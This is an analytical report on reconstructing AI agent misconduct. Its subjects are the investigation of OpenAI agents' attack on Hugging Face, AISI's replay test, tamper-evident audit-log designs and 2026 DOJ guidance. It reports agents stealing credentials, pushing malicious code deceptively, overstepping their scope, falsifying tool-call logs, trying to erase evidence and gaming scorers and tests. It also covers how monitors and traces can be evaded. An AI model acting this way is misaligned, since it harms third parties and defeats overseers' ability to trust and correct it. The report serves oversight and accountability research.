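The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which they could only spot-check. They caught some of its mistakes late. Sol left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, Sol's write-up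 didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first Sol agent might have overstated how concerning it was, because other agents on the message board had approved.

Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Sol was the main reader of the evidence even though it is related to the agents under investigation, which is a reason to trust its account less. The investigators had few alternatives, because nobody could have read the material in the time available. A model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents, and comparing its account with Sol's would at least have shown where the two differed.

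### Gaps in the evidence

An agent's virtual machine sometimes reset, erasing recent activity from the transcript and returning the agent's memory to an earlier state. Other transcripts broke off early. To measure what was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and had Sol look for the moment when an agent wrote each one. Sol found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it found the agent responsible but not the action. One message had no identifiable author.

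The investigators concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be between about 86% and 97%. That is good coverage for a general account, but the gaps may not be random. Some agents tried to trigger resets to erase evidence of cheating, and a successful attempt would have erased its own record. The investigators found only failed attempts, which the agents had discussed at length on the board.

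The board also preserved messages missing from an agent's transcript. The agent had sent two of the 100 messages during a period that a reset erased. It later came across messages of its own and wrote in its trace that it did not remember sending them.

OpenAI's transcripts recorded roughly when each run began and ended but not when each action took place, and the company said it could not reconstruct those times quickly enough. The investigators therefore estimated them. They used any current time that an agent happened to see, for example in a reply from a website, as a fixed point and assumed that the steps between two fixed points were evenly spaced. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times and tried to predict them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions fell within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat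 understates the method's errors, since known times tend to cluster and the errors are larger where there are few of them.

The order of events within a single transcript is usually clear without timestamps, so errors in the estimated times matter mainly when comparing agents. At least three agents seem to have discovered one technique before the agent whose version spread across the board, but the investigators can't rule out errors in their estimates. In a dispute about which agent caused what, an error of a few minutes could change the answer. A timestamp on every action would have avoided the problem.

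The choice of transcripts affected the findings more. For most of the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for keywords linked to the break-in. When they tested this set against 15 random messages about the attack, they could find the writers of only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for the name of the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

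They corrected some of their conclusions after seeing the fuller set of evidence. They had thought PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in messages, was a stage in a project, but it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. They didn't learn until the third visit that agents had falsified the records of some of their own actions. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have published a report based on less than a third of the evidence.

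The new search could also miss agents, because it found only those whose transcripts mentioned the board. Checking the transcripts against messages from the board would not reveal an agent that had joined the attack without using the board. The earlier keyword search partly covered this gap, and the investigators believe that little of the communication took place outside the board.

Readers of the published report depend on a further selection. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and, citing intellectual property, limited the investigators to thirty raw quotations from the traces, compared with more than a hundred in their private report to the company. The investigators paraphrased the rest and marked what they did not understand, including the purpose of some of the agents' plans. A regulator with only the published report would be in much the same position as a customer with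 a summarised trace.

The investigators secured the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they said it had not, except in the places marked in the text. They also acknowledged that they had considered whether a harsh report would deter companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but a fully independent investigator would not have had to consider this.

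### Falsified actions and candid reasoning

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls, so the action log does not match what happened. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The true number is probably higher, because Sol missed several cases and a highly successful forgery might go undetected. Wijk and colleagues doubt that there were any such forgeries, because they would expect to also see some attempts of intermediate quality, and they found none.

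In its technical report, published on the same day, OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate recorded actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the account of Wijk and colleagues, who had not read that report and who describe altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if graders and monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI had not observed the same cases. Anyone who wanted to rely on these transcripts in court would need to know which explanation is correct.

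The falsified calls complicate the argument for leaving reasoning out of the record. Pan and others prefer the action log because an agent can write that it did something when it did not. Here the action log was wrong in places, and the traces helped to expose the errors. One agent ran a command, received a false output and then wrote excitedly in its trace that the forgery had worked. An investigator with only the action log would have seen a strange result and might have blamed a software fault. Storing logs where an agent cannot alter them would protect the record of actions, but an investigator would still need the trace to learn why an agent had wanted to change it.

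At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or about 50% under a looser definition. In every case the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not a human reader. A search of all the transcripts found no agent planning to alter its reasoning to fool the scorer. This is odd because a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen their plans to cheat. One agent briefly wondered whether its reasoning was logged ("Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?").

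The investigators are unsure why. They suggest that OpenAI's efforts to avoid training on traces may have taught the agents that scorers do not read them, or that the agents may have known of this policy. The agents may also have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge of how such scorers work.

If the first explanation is right, the incident is evidence from outside the laboratory for Baker and colleagues' advice to leave traces unrestricted. The agents attacked another company and falsified their actions to raise their score, but on this explanation they left their reasoning undisguised because training had given them no reason to hide it, so OpenAI could use it to investigate them.

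However, the finding relies on what the agents wrote, and a search of traces would miss any thought an agent kept out of them. The message board is some reassurance, because agents discussed their other methods of deception there in detail. The finding may also not hold for later models. Astra can control its trace far better than earlier models could, and its successors may learn from reports of this incident that investigators read traces closely.

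### What the traces established

The action log shows agents stealing credentials and copying private datasets, including one from a related benchmark. The natural conclusion is that they were trying to get the answers, and OpenAI's technical report mostly describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

The traces suggest a different main motive. Sol classified the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment:

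| Reason that appeared in the trace | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

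Most agents had more than one motive. When Sol had to choose a primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications, so the exact numbers are weak evidence.

Evidence from outside the traces supports the general finding. Messages on the board show that agents could produce valid flags by 9 July, two days before the attack, and that they thought a flag alone would not be enough. Some agents also gave up their own chances of success so that the group could learn more about the scorer. Agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that might ruin their runs, and one with plenty of budget left agreed to end its run early after others urged it to. Agents that wanted only the answer to their own task would have had little reason to do this.

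The traces are also the best evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had decided the attack was part of its task. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't."

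Some of the reasoning in the traces had no corresponding action. Between three and six agents considered warning a human, but none did. In an action log, those agents would look the same as the hundreds that never considered it.

The traces record both sides of one exchange. An agent found access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. Its trace records a worry that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent's trace shows it reading the request, reaching the same objection and deciding to refuse. The refusal then appears on the board, and the first agent's trace records that it will not send the email. The two traces and two messages agree with each other and with what happened next, which makes them far stronger evidence than a single trace, and they also count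 in the agents' favour.

The board could not have replaced the traces as evidence. Any agent could post under any name, so investigators needed the transcripts to tell who had written a message. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted, after which nineteen agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Agents had also gained administrator access to the repository by 19 July, so they could have edited the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators think this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

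None of this proves that the stated reasons caused the behaviour, because nobody edited an agent's reasoning and reran the agent to see whether it still attacked. But the investigators had independent explanations from hundreds of similar agents and a second record to check them against, both of which the manufacturer in the bracket case lacks. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, so the same material may soon matter in court.

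### OpenAI's reading of its training traces

The outside investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the only account of this comes from OpenAI, which used its monitors to search the traces and actions of millions of past runs.

OpenAI found that its agents had learned much of this conduct during training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for files and access they were not supposed to have. OpenAI also measured unauthorised communication between agents over a training run that contributed to the model. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

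Individual cases suggest how this happened. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test, copied the original and handed it in. In its trace, the agent raised the possibility of a "grading integrity issue" and then dismissed it, writing "We just need solve. Fine." It received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. An action log would have shown the copying, but the trace also shows that the agent had recognised a possible problem.

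These trends deserve some caution because each was measured in one training run and no one outside OpenAI has checked the results. For the increase in probing, OpenAI shows only part of the run. The monitors looked for behaviour OpenAI already knew about. A rising rate can also mean that agents wrote more openly in their traces about the same conduct, although the reviews covered actions as well.

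The review supports keeping training traces, because without them OpenAI could not have measured how the more serious misconduct grew during training. It also shows that keeping traces achieves little by itself. OpenAI had evidence of the problem in its files for weeks before the attack but searched for it only afterwards.

### Replay as a check on traces

Another way to test an explanation is to put the model back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it behaves differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after an incident of its own. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5,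 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

One defence of the model is that it thought the project was part of the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, reports that AISI tested this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. Either the misunderstanding did not cause the attacks, or the model did not believe what AISI told it.

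AISI also asked the model about the attack separately, and it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Anyone who relied on that answer would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Replay has an advantage over traces and interviews here because it measures what the model does without depending on the model's account of itself.

But a replay may not recreate the original conditions. In the same scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often wrote that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they were better behaved or because they detected the test. As models get better at detecting tests, a replay without an attack will become less informative. Replay also produces a rate, like the reruns of the bracket order, so it cannot establish what caused a particular attack.

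The Hugging Face attack would be much harder to replay. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible for about 95% of the agents, and neither the investigators nor OpenAI's researchers could run it. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it also removed the best way to check the traces. Even with the model, a replay would have to recreate the interactions of more than a thousand agents over several days, and a small early difference might change what they did later.

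In a simpler experiment, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym tasks, then gave the model the same instructions and surrounding software as the models its customers use. The rate of compromise fell by a factor of more than 100. This is useful evidence about safeguards, but it does little to explain why the agents in July behaved as they did.

### Who may read the raw traces

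The terms of the investigation drew as much criticism as the incident. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that OpenAI, which built the model, chose the investigators and decided what they could see. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards, which began in May, and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Jackson and Ford also report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

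OpenAI also disclosed more than it had to. It shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks of the attack and invited the investigators back twice after they complained about gaps in the data. The investigators consider this an excellent precedent. The public learned more as a result. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what outsiders already knew, and the independent one was far more revealing.

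Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Publishing the transcripts in full would be risky, because they record attack methods and stolen credentials along with the reasoning. That risk is a good reason to restrict who reads them, but it doesn't justify letting the company under investigation choose the readers.

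After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has a legal duty to investigate and can take the flight recorders. The airline does not choose the investigator. An equivalent body for AI would need the authority to demand raw traces, decide which period and which agents to examine, and make a company preserve the model for replay. It would also need staff who could interpret the material, and many people who can do this now work for AI companies or for evaluators that depend on those companies' cooperation. In a post that Jackson and Ford quote, Cotra argued that outsiders should not have to rely on companies to share data or bring in investigators voluntarily.

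Since then, two companies have made more lasting arrangements with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees' and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the evaluators' reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

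Evaluators who already know a company's systems could start an investigation sooner and would be harder to mislead with a partial set of transcripts. In July, that familiarity might have saved Wijk and colleagues the two visits they spent largely on incomplete data. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these evaluators rely on contracts with the companies they examine. The contracts also don't help a victim such as Hugging Face, which would still have to ask OpenAI or a court for access to the reasoning of the agents that attacked it.

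## Tamper-evident audit trails for agents

A tamper-evident log would have let the Hugging Face investigators check whether agents had edited the message board. Engineers have known how to build such logs since the 1990s, and in 2026 several groups adapted them to AI agents. Most of these designs keep the text of the agent's reasoning out of the log.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns text into a short string of characters called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The bracket order might produce the three entries below. Their hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. SHA-256, the function most of these designs use, produces 64.

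| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:10. Set contract price to $47. | None |
| 2 | 02:14:15. Order 1,060 units. Approval: none. | 3fa8 |
| 3 | 02:14:15. Supplier's system accepts the order. | 91c2 |

Suppose a week later somebody changes entry 2 to read "Approval: night manager". An auditor checks the log by recalculating the hash of each entry and comparing it with the hash stored in the next entry. Entry 2 now hashes to e07d, but entry 3 still contains 91c2, so the check fails. The auditor learns that entry 2 has changed since the software wrote entry 3, but not what it used to say.

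A forger who controls the whole file can get round this by putting e07d into entry 3 and recalculating every later hash. The last entry is even easier to change undetected, because no later entry contains its hash. In tests of *Agent Flight Recorder*, a research prototype, a hash chain alone exposed edits at nine of ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries and missed the edit to the last entry. The simulated forger did not recalculate the later hashes, so the result is little evidence of how the chain would perform against one who did.

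### Merkle trees

To connect one entry with the end of a hash chain, an auditor has to work through everything in between. Checking an entry in a Merkle tree is much quicker. With four entries, the software hashes each entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and then hashes the two resulting hashes into a single root. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the manufacturer supplies that entry, the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with a root saved earlier.

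The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. Twenty doublings cover 1,048,576 entries, so the proof for a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor does not have to see the other entries, which may concern other suppliers or employees.

*Agent Flight Recorder* puts every 100 entries into a tree and links each batch to the one before:

batch root = hash(Merkle root of this batch + previous batch root)

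If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch root no longer matches. The saved root also covers the last entry in each batch, so a change to the final entry in the chain can be detected even though no later entry follows it.

### Signatures and outside anchors

A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key approved an exact piece of text. It prevents an outsider from adding entries in the manufacturer's name and makes it hard for the manufacturer to disown entries it has signed. But the manufacturer could still rewrite the log and sign it again.

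Anchoring makes it possible to detect when a log's owner has rewritten it. The owner regularly deposits the latest root with somebody it does not control, such as a timestamping service, or publishes it on a blockchain. If the owner later rewrites the log, the new root will not match the deposited one. Anchoring also exposes a fork, in which the owner shows two people different versions of the log, each internally consistent. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests, anchoring detected all forks, and no other layer detected any.

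| Attack | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Changing, deleting or reordering entries without recalculating later hashes | Hash chain |
| Changing the last entry in a batch | Merkle root saved before the change |
| Adding an entry in another party's name | Signature |
| Rewriting the log and recalculating every hash | Anchor made before the rewrite |
| Showing different people different versions | Anchor |
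| Recording something false, or leaving an action out | None of these |

Entries remain exposed until somebody anchors them, so frequent anchoring is safer but costs more. *Agent Flight Recorder* estimates the cost for 100,000 entries on the Ethereum blockchain and on a cheaper network built on top of it, assuming fixed prices and one entry a second:

| Entries per anchor | Time exposed | Cheaper network | Ethereum itself |
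|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

When an agent makes few entries, they stay exposed to tampering for longer. If the purchasing agent makes 50 entries a night, a batch of 100 takes two nights to fill, so the manufacturer should also anchor entries at fixed times, even if the batch isn't full.

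Many companies don't need a blockchain to make their audit trails tamper-evident. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, a hash chain on storage that cannot be overwritten is enough for internal audits. Two firms that already trust the same timestamping service can use it instead of a blockchain. A public blockchain is most useful to parties that had not agreed on a neutral third party before their dispute.

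### A false statement, perfectly preserved

Suppose the agent wrote at 02:14 that no manager was online, when in fact the night manager was. The recording software hashes the remark, links it to the previous entry, signs it and anchors it two minutes later. Two years later, every check passes, which proves that the log has contained the remark since that night. To find out whether the remark was true, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the approval system's login records.

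A signature proves only that a record is the one somebody signed. It cannot show that the record matches what the agent did, or that the reasoning in it reflects the computation behind the order. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for agent transcripts. A presentation of it at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, overstated what signing can prove by advertising "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

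An intact chain of log entries does not show that the log is complete. If the purchasing agent can also order by email, but the recorder covers only the ordering tool, an emailed order leaves no entry and the chain stays intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* expressly excludes completeness from its goals. It suggests that the recorder could in future run in protected hardware that certifies which software is running. An outsider could then confirm that nobody had switched off or modified the recorder, though an agent might still find a way around it.

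### How four designs treat reasoning

Nian and colleagues call their five conditions for an audit record dimensions, and pair each with a question for the auditor:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Possible gap in the bracket log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows an order but no price or quantity. |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier attempt at $50 that the approval rule blocked. |
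| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the agent complied? | It has no field for approvals. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It does not identify who gave the agent the task. |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Any administrator can edit it unnoticed. |

One integrity scale runs from level 0, for no protection, to level 3, for signed records. It has no level for anchoring, so a signed log gets the top grade even if its owner could rewrite it and sign it again.

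To show that such logs are practical, Nian and colleagues used Aegis, their own software, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Their design records an agent's actions but not its reasoning. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible beside the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on their own tools and have not audited a deployed system from start to finish.

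*Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately excludes reasoning. It stores eight kinds of information about each action, including policy checks, approvals and effects. Its "intent" field contains only the tool call the model proposed. For the bracket order, that field would read "order 1,060 units", without the reason for the order. The recorder adds about 48 microseconds per entry, far less than Aegis, partly because it does not evaluate policy itself.

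Its structured fields also make evidence easier to find. In a simulated attack, a text search of an ordinary log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A query on the corresponding field returned only that one. The researchers planted the incident and wrote the queries themselves, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

The other two designs are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless somebody renews them. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format that stores hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs instead of the text. An entry for a decision may include a hash of the reasoning and the number of alternatives the agent considered, so an auditor could learn that there were two alternatives but not what they were. The log also stores tool parameters only as hashes, so the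 price and quantity of the bracket order would be lost unless somebody kept them in a separate file. Without that file, the log would fail the first of Nian and colleagues' dimensions.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a wider system in which users, agents and outside services all produce records. Its plan for recording conversations covers reasoning traces "where exposed by the model" and would let a company keep the text under its own control and register only a hash.

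Neither draft is an adopted standard. The IETF's tracker lists Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, and the first version of Sharif's, as individual submissions outside the streams through which documents become published standards. The "Standards Track" label on Sharif's draft indicates only what Sharif intends for it.

| Design | Standing | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | Research paper | Left out |
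| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Research prototype | Deliberately left out |
| Sharif | Individual draft, revised August 2026 | Optional hash, with the text elsewhere |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft, revised September 2026 | Included where the model exposes it, or hashed with the text elsewhere |

None of the four calls for a summary, but customers can often read only a summary, so "where exposed" could mean the summarised trace. Sharif's hash has the same problem because its definition does not distinguish raw reasoning from a summary. If the manufacturer hashed the summary, the hash could not authenticate a raw trace that the provider produced later.

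### A recorder the agent cannot control

An agent that writes its own log can leave out an order or sign a false account of it with a valid key. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified recorded tool calls. The recorder should therefore be separate software with its own signing key, placed where every tool call has to pass through it. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another Internet-Draft, assigns the signing key to the platform that runs the log, so that an agent cannot forge its own trail. Sharif lets agents with little or no verified identity keep their own logs, but recommends an independent recorder for the rest.

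The timing of entries also matters, because a log written entirely after the event cannot prove that a policy check came before the action. The first version of Sharif's draft accepted such logs. The August version requires the recorder to log a refusal, or a referral to a human, before the action could run. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires an entry before any action that moves money or changes outside data. In the bracket case, such an entry could show that the software compared the order with the approval limit before sending it.

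Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is doubtful if the manufacturer runs the recorder, because the manufacturer may be the party in court. The draft's implementation notes partly address this by recommending a second, append-only copy controlled by someone else, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor. The auditor is the better choice, since a compliance team works for the same company.

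### When three companies hold the evidence

For the bracket order, the model's provider has the raw trace, if it kept one. The manufacturer has its instructions to the agent, its approval rules and the action log, and the supplier has the order as it arrived. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each party record its own side and attach a shared identifier, so that an auditor can match the records. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent had dealt with a booking agency's agent, which had dealt with an airline's. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which agent was at fault.

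Separate records can also corroborate one another. If the manufacturer altered its log to show a price of $50, the supplier's would still show $47. This works best if each service records the request it received rather than the agent's description of it, as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose.

The arrangement fails if one party keeps no record or refuses to hand it over. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot help when a service refuses to record what happened or when all the parties collude. If the provider deletes the only readable copy of the trace, an anchored hash can prove that something existed but cannot recover it. Nian and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of how several companies, each with part of the evidence, could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing all of it.

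One method for auditing agents when logs are missing subtly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor who has the keys can estimate which agent wrote each part of a shared text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a harsher test with every agent identifier removed, correct attribution fell to between 22% and 24%, though rival methods reached about 4% at most. The method can help establish which agent wrote something, but not whether an action complied with policy. It also works only if the pattern was built into the agents before they wrote the text.

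### Records that are both tamper-evident and erasable

A company may be asked to delete personal data from a tamper-evident log. The purchasing agent's trace, for example, might name the manager who was offline. To allow deletion without breaking the chain, companies usually keep the text outside it. The software adds a long random string, called a salt, to the text and hashes the two together. It puts the hash in the chain and the text and salt in a separate store. To erase the entry, the company deletes the text and salt. The hash stays in the chain, so every later link still passes the check.

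The salt prevents guessing. Suppose a competitor obtains an unsalted hash of the bracket order and knows the format of the entry. The competitor could try every quantity up to 10,000 with every whole-dollar price up to $200. An ordinary laptop can hash all two million combinations in seconds, and one would match.

The European Data Protection Board considered the same problem for blockchains in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, published in final form in July 2026. According to the news site PPC Land, the guidelines warn that hashes without a salt or secret key are generally not sufficient protection. Sharif's draft specifies plain SHA-256 hashes and describes the fingerprint of an entry's content as impossible to reverse. A long trace would be very hard to guess, but the parameters of a short tool call might not be.

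A company can also encrypt the text and later delete the key. This is convenient when copies of the encrypted text exist in several places, but the text becomes readable again if someone breaks the encryption. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives the key for each entry from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who still has the batch key can recreate a deleted entry key. To delete an entry this way, the company must also destroy the batch key, after first re-encrypting or separately protecting any other entries it wants to keep.

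After the company erases a reasoning entry, an auditor can still see that the entry existed, where it came in the sequence and when the recorder wrote it. The tool calls before and after it remain intact. In the bracket case, the log would show that the agent wrote something two seconds before it placed the order, but not that it wrote about the manager's absence.

Sometimes another party still has a copy of the text. An unsalted hash would let an auditor confirm that the copy is genuine, but it would also let a stranger confirm a guess at the text. To check a salted hash, the auditor also needs the salt, which the company may have deleted. Sharif's draft keeps an unsalted fingerprint after deletion to prove that the content existed, so it preserves more evidence but protects privacy less.

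Someone can also delete an entry under a pretext. In Sharif's format, a deleted entry leaves a "tombstone" with the original hash, the date of deletion and a reason such as a privacy request. The tombstone reveals the deletion but cannot show that the stated reason was genuine. A proposal presented at another IETF meeting has the same weakness. It would let the holder of a transcript remove a single reasoning entry that contains personal data and keep the rest. An entry that names the absent manager could be removed on those grounds, even though it may be the one the dispute is about.

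### Whether to leave reasoning out of the formal record

*Agent Flight Recorder* gives several reasons for excluding reasoning traces from the log. Traces vary between providers and model versions, they raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging them. A court might also give an unfaithful trace more weight because it carries a valid signature. Finally, an auditor can check compliance with many rules from the logged actions alone, such as a rule that orders above $50,000 need a signature.

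But an audit based on actions would pass the bracket order because the order was below the limit. A rule against cutting a price to avoid approval depends on the agent's purpose, which the log does not contain. Nian and colleagues restrict their method to rules that a machine can check from recorded fields and leave rules that depend on meaning as an open problem.

The manufacturer could instead require approval whenever an agent changes a price shortly before an order within 5% of the limit. The bracket order was within 0.4%, so this rule would have stopped it whatever the agent's motive. But the rule would also delay honest price changes, and someone has to anticipate each trick. Such rules are often enough to prevent harm, but they are less useful in an investigation like the Hugging Face one, where investigators had to establish why the agents acted.

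Investigators may still obtain a trace that was left out of the formal record if the provider keeps it for monitoring. They would then have a tamper-evident log of the agent's actions but an unprotected file of its reasoning, which the provider could have edited undetected. Including a salted hash of the trace in the formal record would make later edits detectable without revealing the text. The text could stay in a restricted store with its own deletion date.

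Ideally the provider would supply the hash, since it has the raw trace. But if the manufacturer receives the agent's reasoning in encrypted form, it could keep the encrypted file and add its hash to the chain that night without the provider's help. In a dispute, the provider would decrypt the file while an auditor watched, and the hash would show that nobody had replaced the file since that night. This would work only if the provider had kept the key and agreed to use it.

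Hashing traces would add to the legal pressure on developers to clean them up, because incriminating remarks would be harder to deny. But the same techniques can protect the training logs that show what each grader received. An anchored hash chain would prevent a developer from rewriting those logs unnoticed after a dispute began, though it could not prove that the developer had logged every grader.

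## The US Justice Department's 2026 guidance and liability for what an agent did

Hash chains and anchors protect only the records that a company decides to keep. On 3 December 2026 the US Attorney General, Todd Blanche, told federal prosecutors to examine that decision. His nine-page memorandum explains how to judge the compliance programme (the internal arrangements for obeying the law) of a company that develops or uses AI. Less than three weeks earlier, California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can prosecute or sue the agent, so in both cases a reasoning trace matters for what it can prove about people and companies.

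### What prosecutors will ask

Blanche's memorandum refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", a term that a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to adopt. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Blanche ties the term to a statutory definition broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools as well as the most advanced models. Robinson's opening example, an agent that reprices a supplier contract and books the order overnight, resembles the bracket order.

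Several of the memorandum's six principles apply to such an agent. The first is that using AI "does not change the elements of an offense", meaning the facts a prosecutor must prove. Owners are not criminals just because their agent behaved unexpectedly, but handing it a task does not protect them from liability. Prosecutors still need a responsible person who took part with the state of mind the offence requires, such as knowledge, wilfulness or wilful blindness.

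Prosecutors judge the company's controls separately. Under most statutes, weak controls do not prove a guilty mind, though Blanche notes exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering. Misconduct also does not prove that the controls were bad. When a company delegates work to an agent, prosecutors should look at what it allowed the agent to do, who was responsible for oversight and whether the controls were reasonable for the risks. An instruction to "follow the law" is not enough. The manufacturer could not defend itself just by pointing to a line in the agent's prompt about approval limits.

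The test for records is whether they "permit a reliable account" of the human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions around the company's use of AI, and of what the system did. Robinson says prosecutors might ask, among other things, whether independent staff can rebuild an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. To answer the first question for the bracket order, an auditor would have to trace the agent's actions from the manufacturer's instructions, through the ordering tool, to the supplier's system. The shared identifiers that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose would make that much easier.

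Neither the test nor these two questions mention the system's reasoning. A company could apparently meet the test with an action log, the agent's instructions and the approval records, which is close to what Nian and colleagues recommend. But the word "warnings" may make traces relevant indirectly. If a monitor flags a remark in a trace and an employee dismisses the alert, a prosecutor will need to see the remark to judge whether the dismissal was sensible.

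Blanche gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. They should ask whether it was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. A company that uses a model to draft advertisements could justify it easily. The manufacturer would need a stronger justification, because its agent spends money without supervision. It could still defend the choice if it had stored the prompts, tool calls and outputs on its own systems, since zero data retention limits only what the provider keeps. Some companies choose zero data retention to comply with privacy laws, and Robinson lists their treatment as something to watch.

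*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memorandum creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular technology, testing method or recordkeeping procedure. A company that cannot account for its agent's actions therefore breaks no rule in the memorandum. The department does not intend to act as a "general regulator" of AI, and its Super Intelligence Task Force may revise the guidance.

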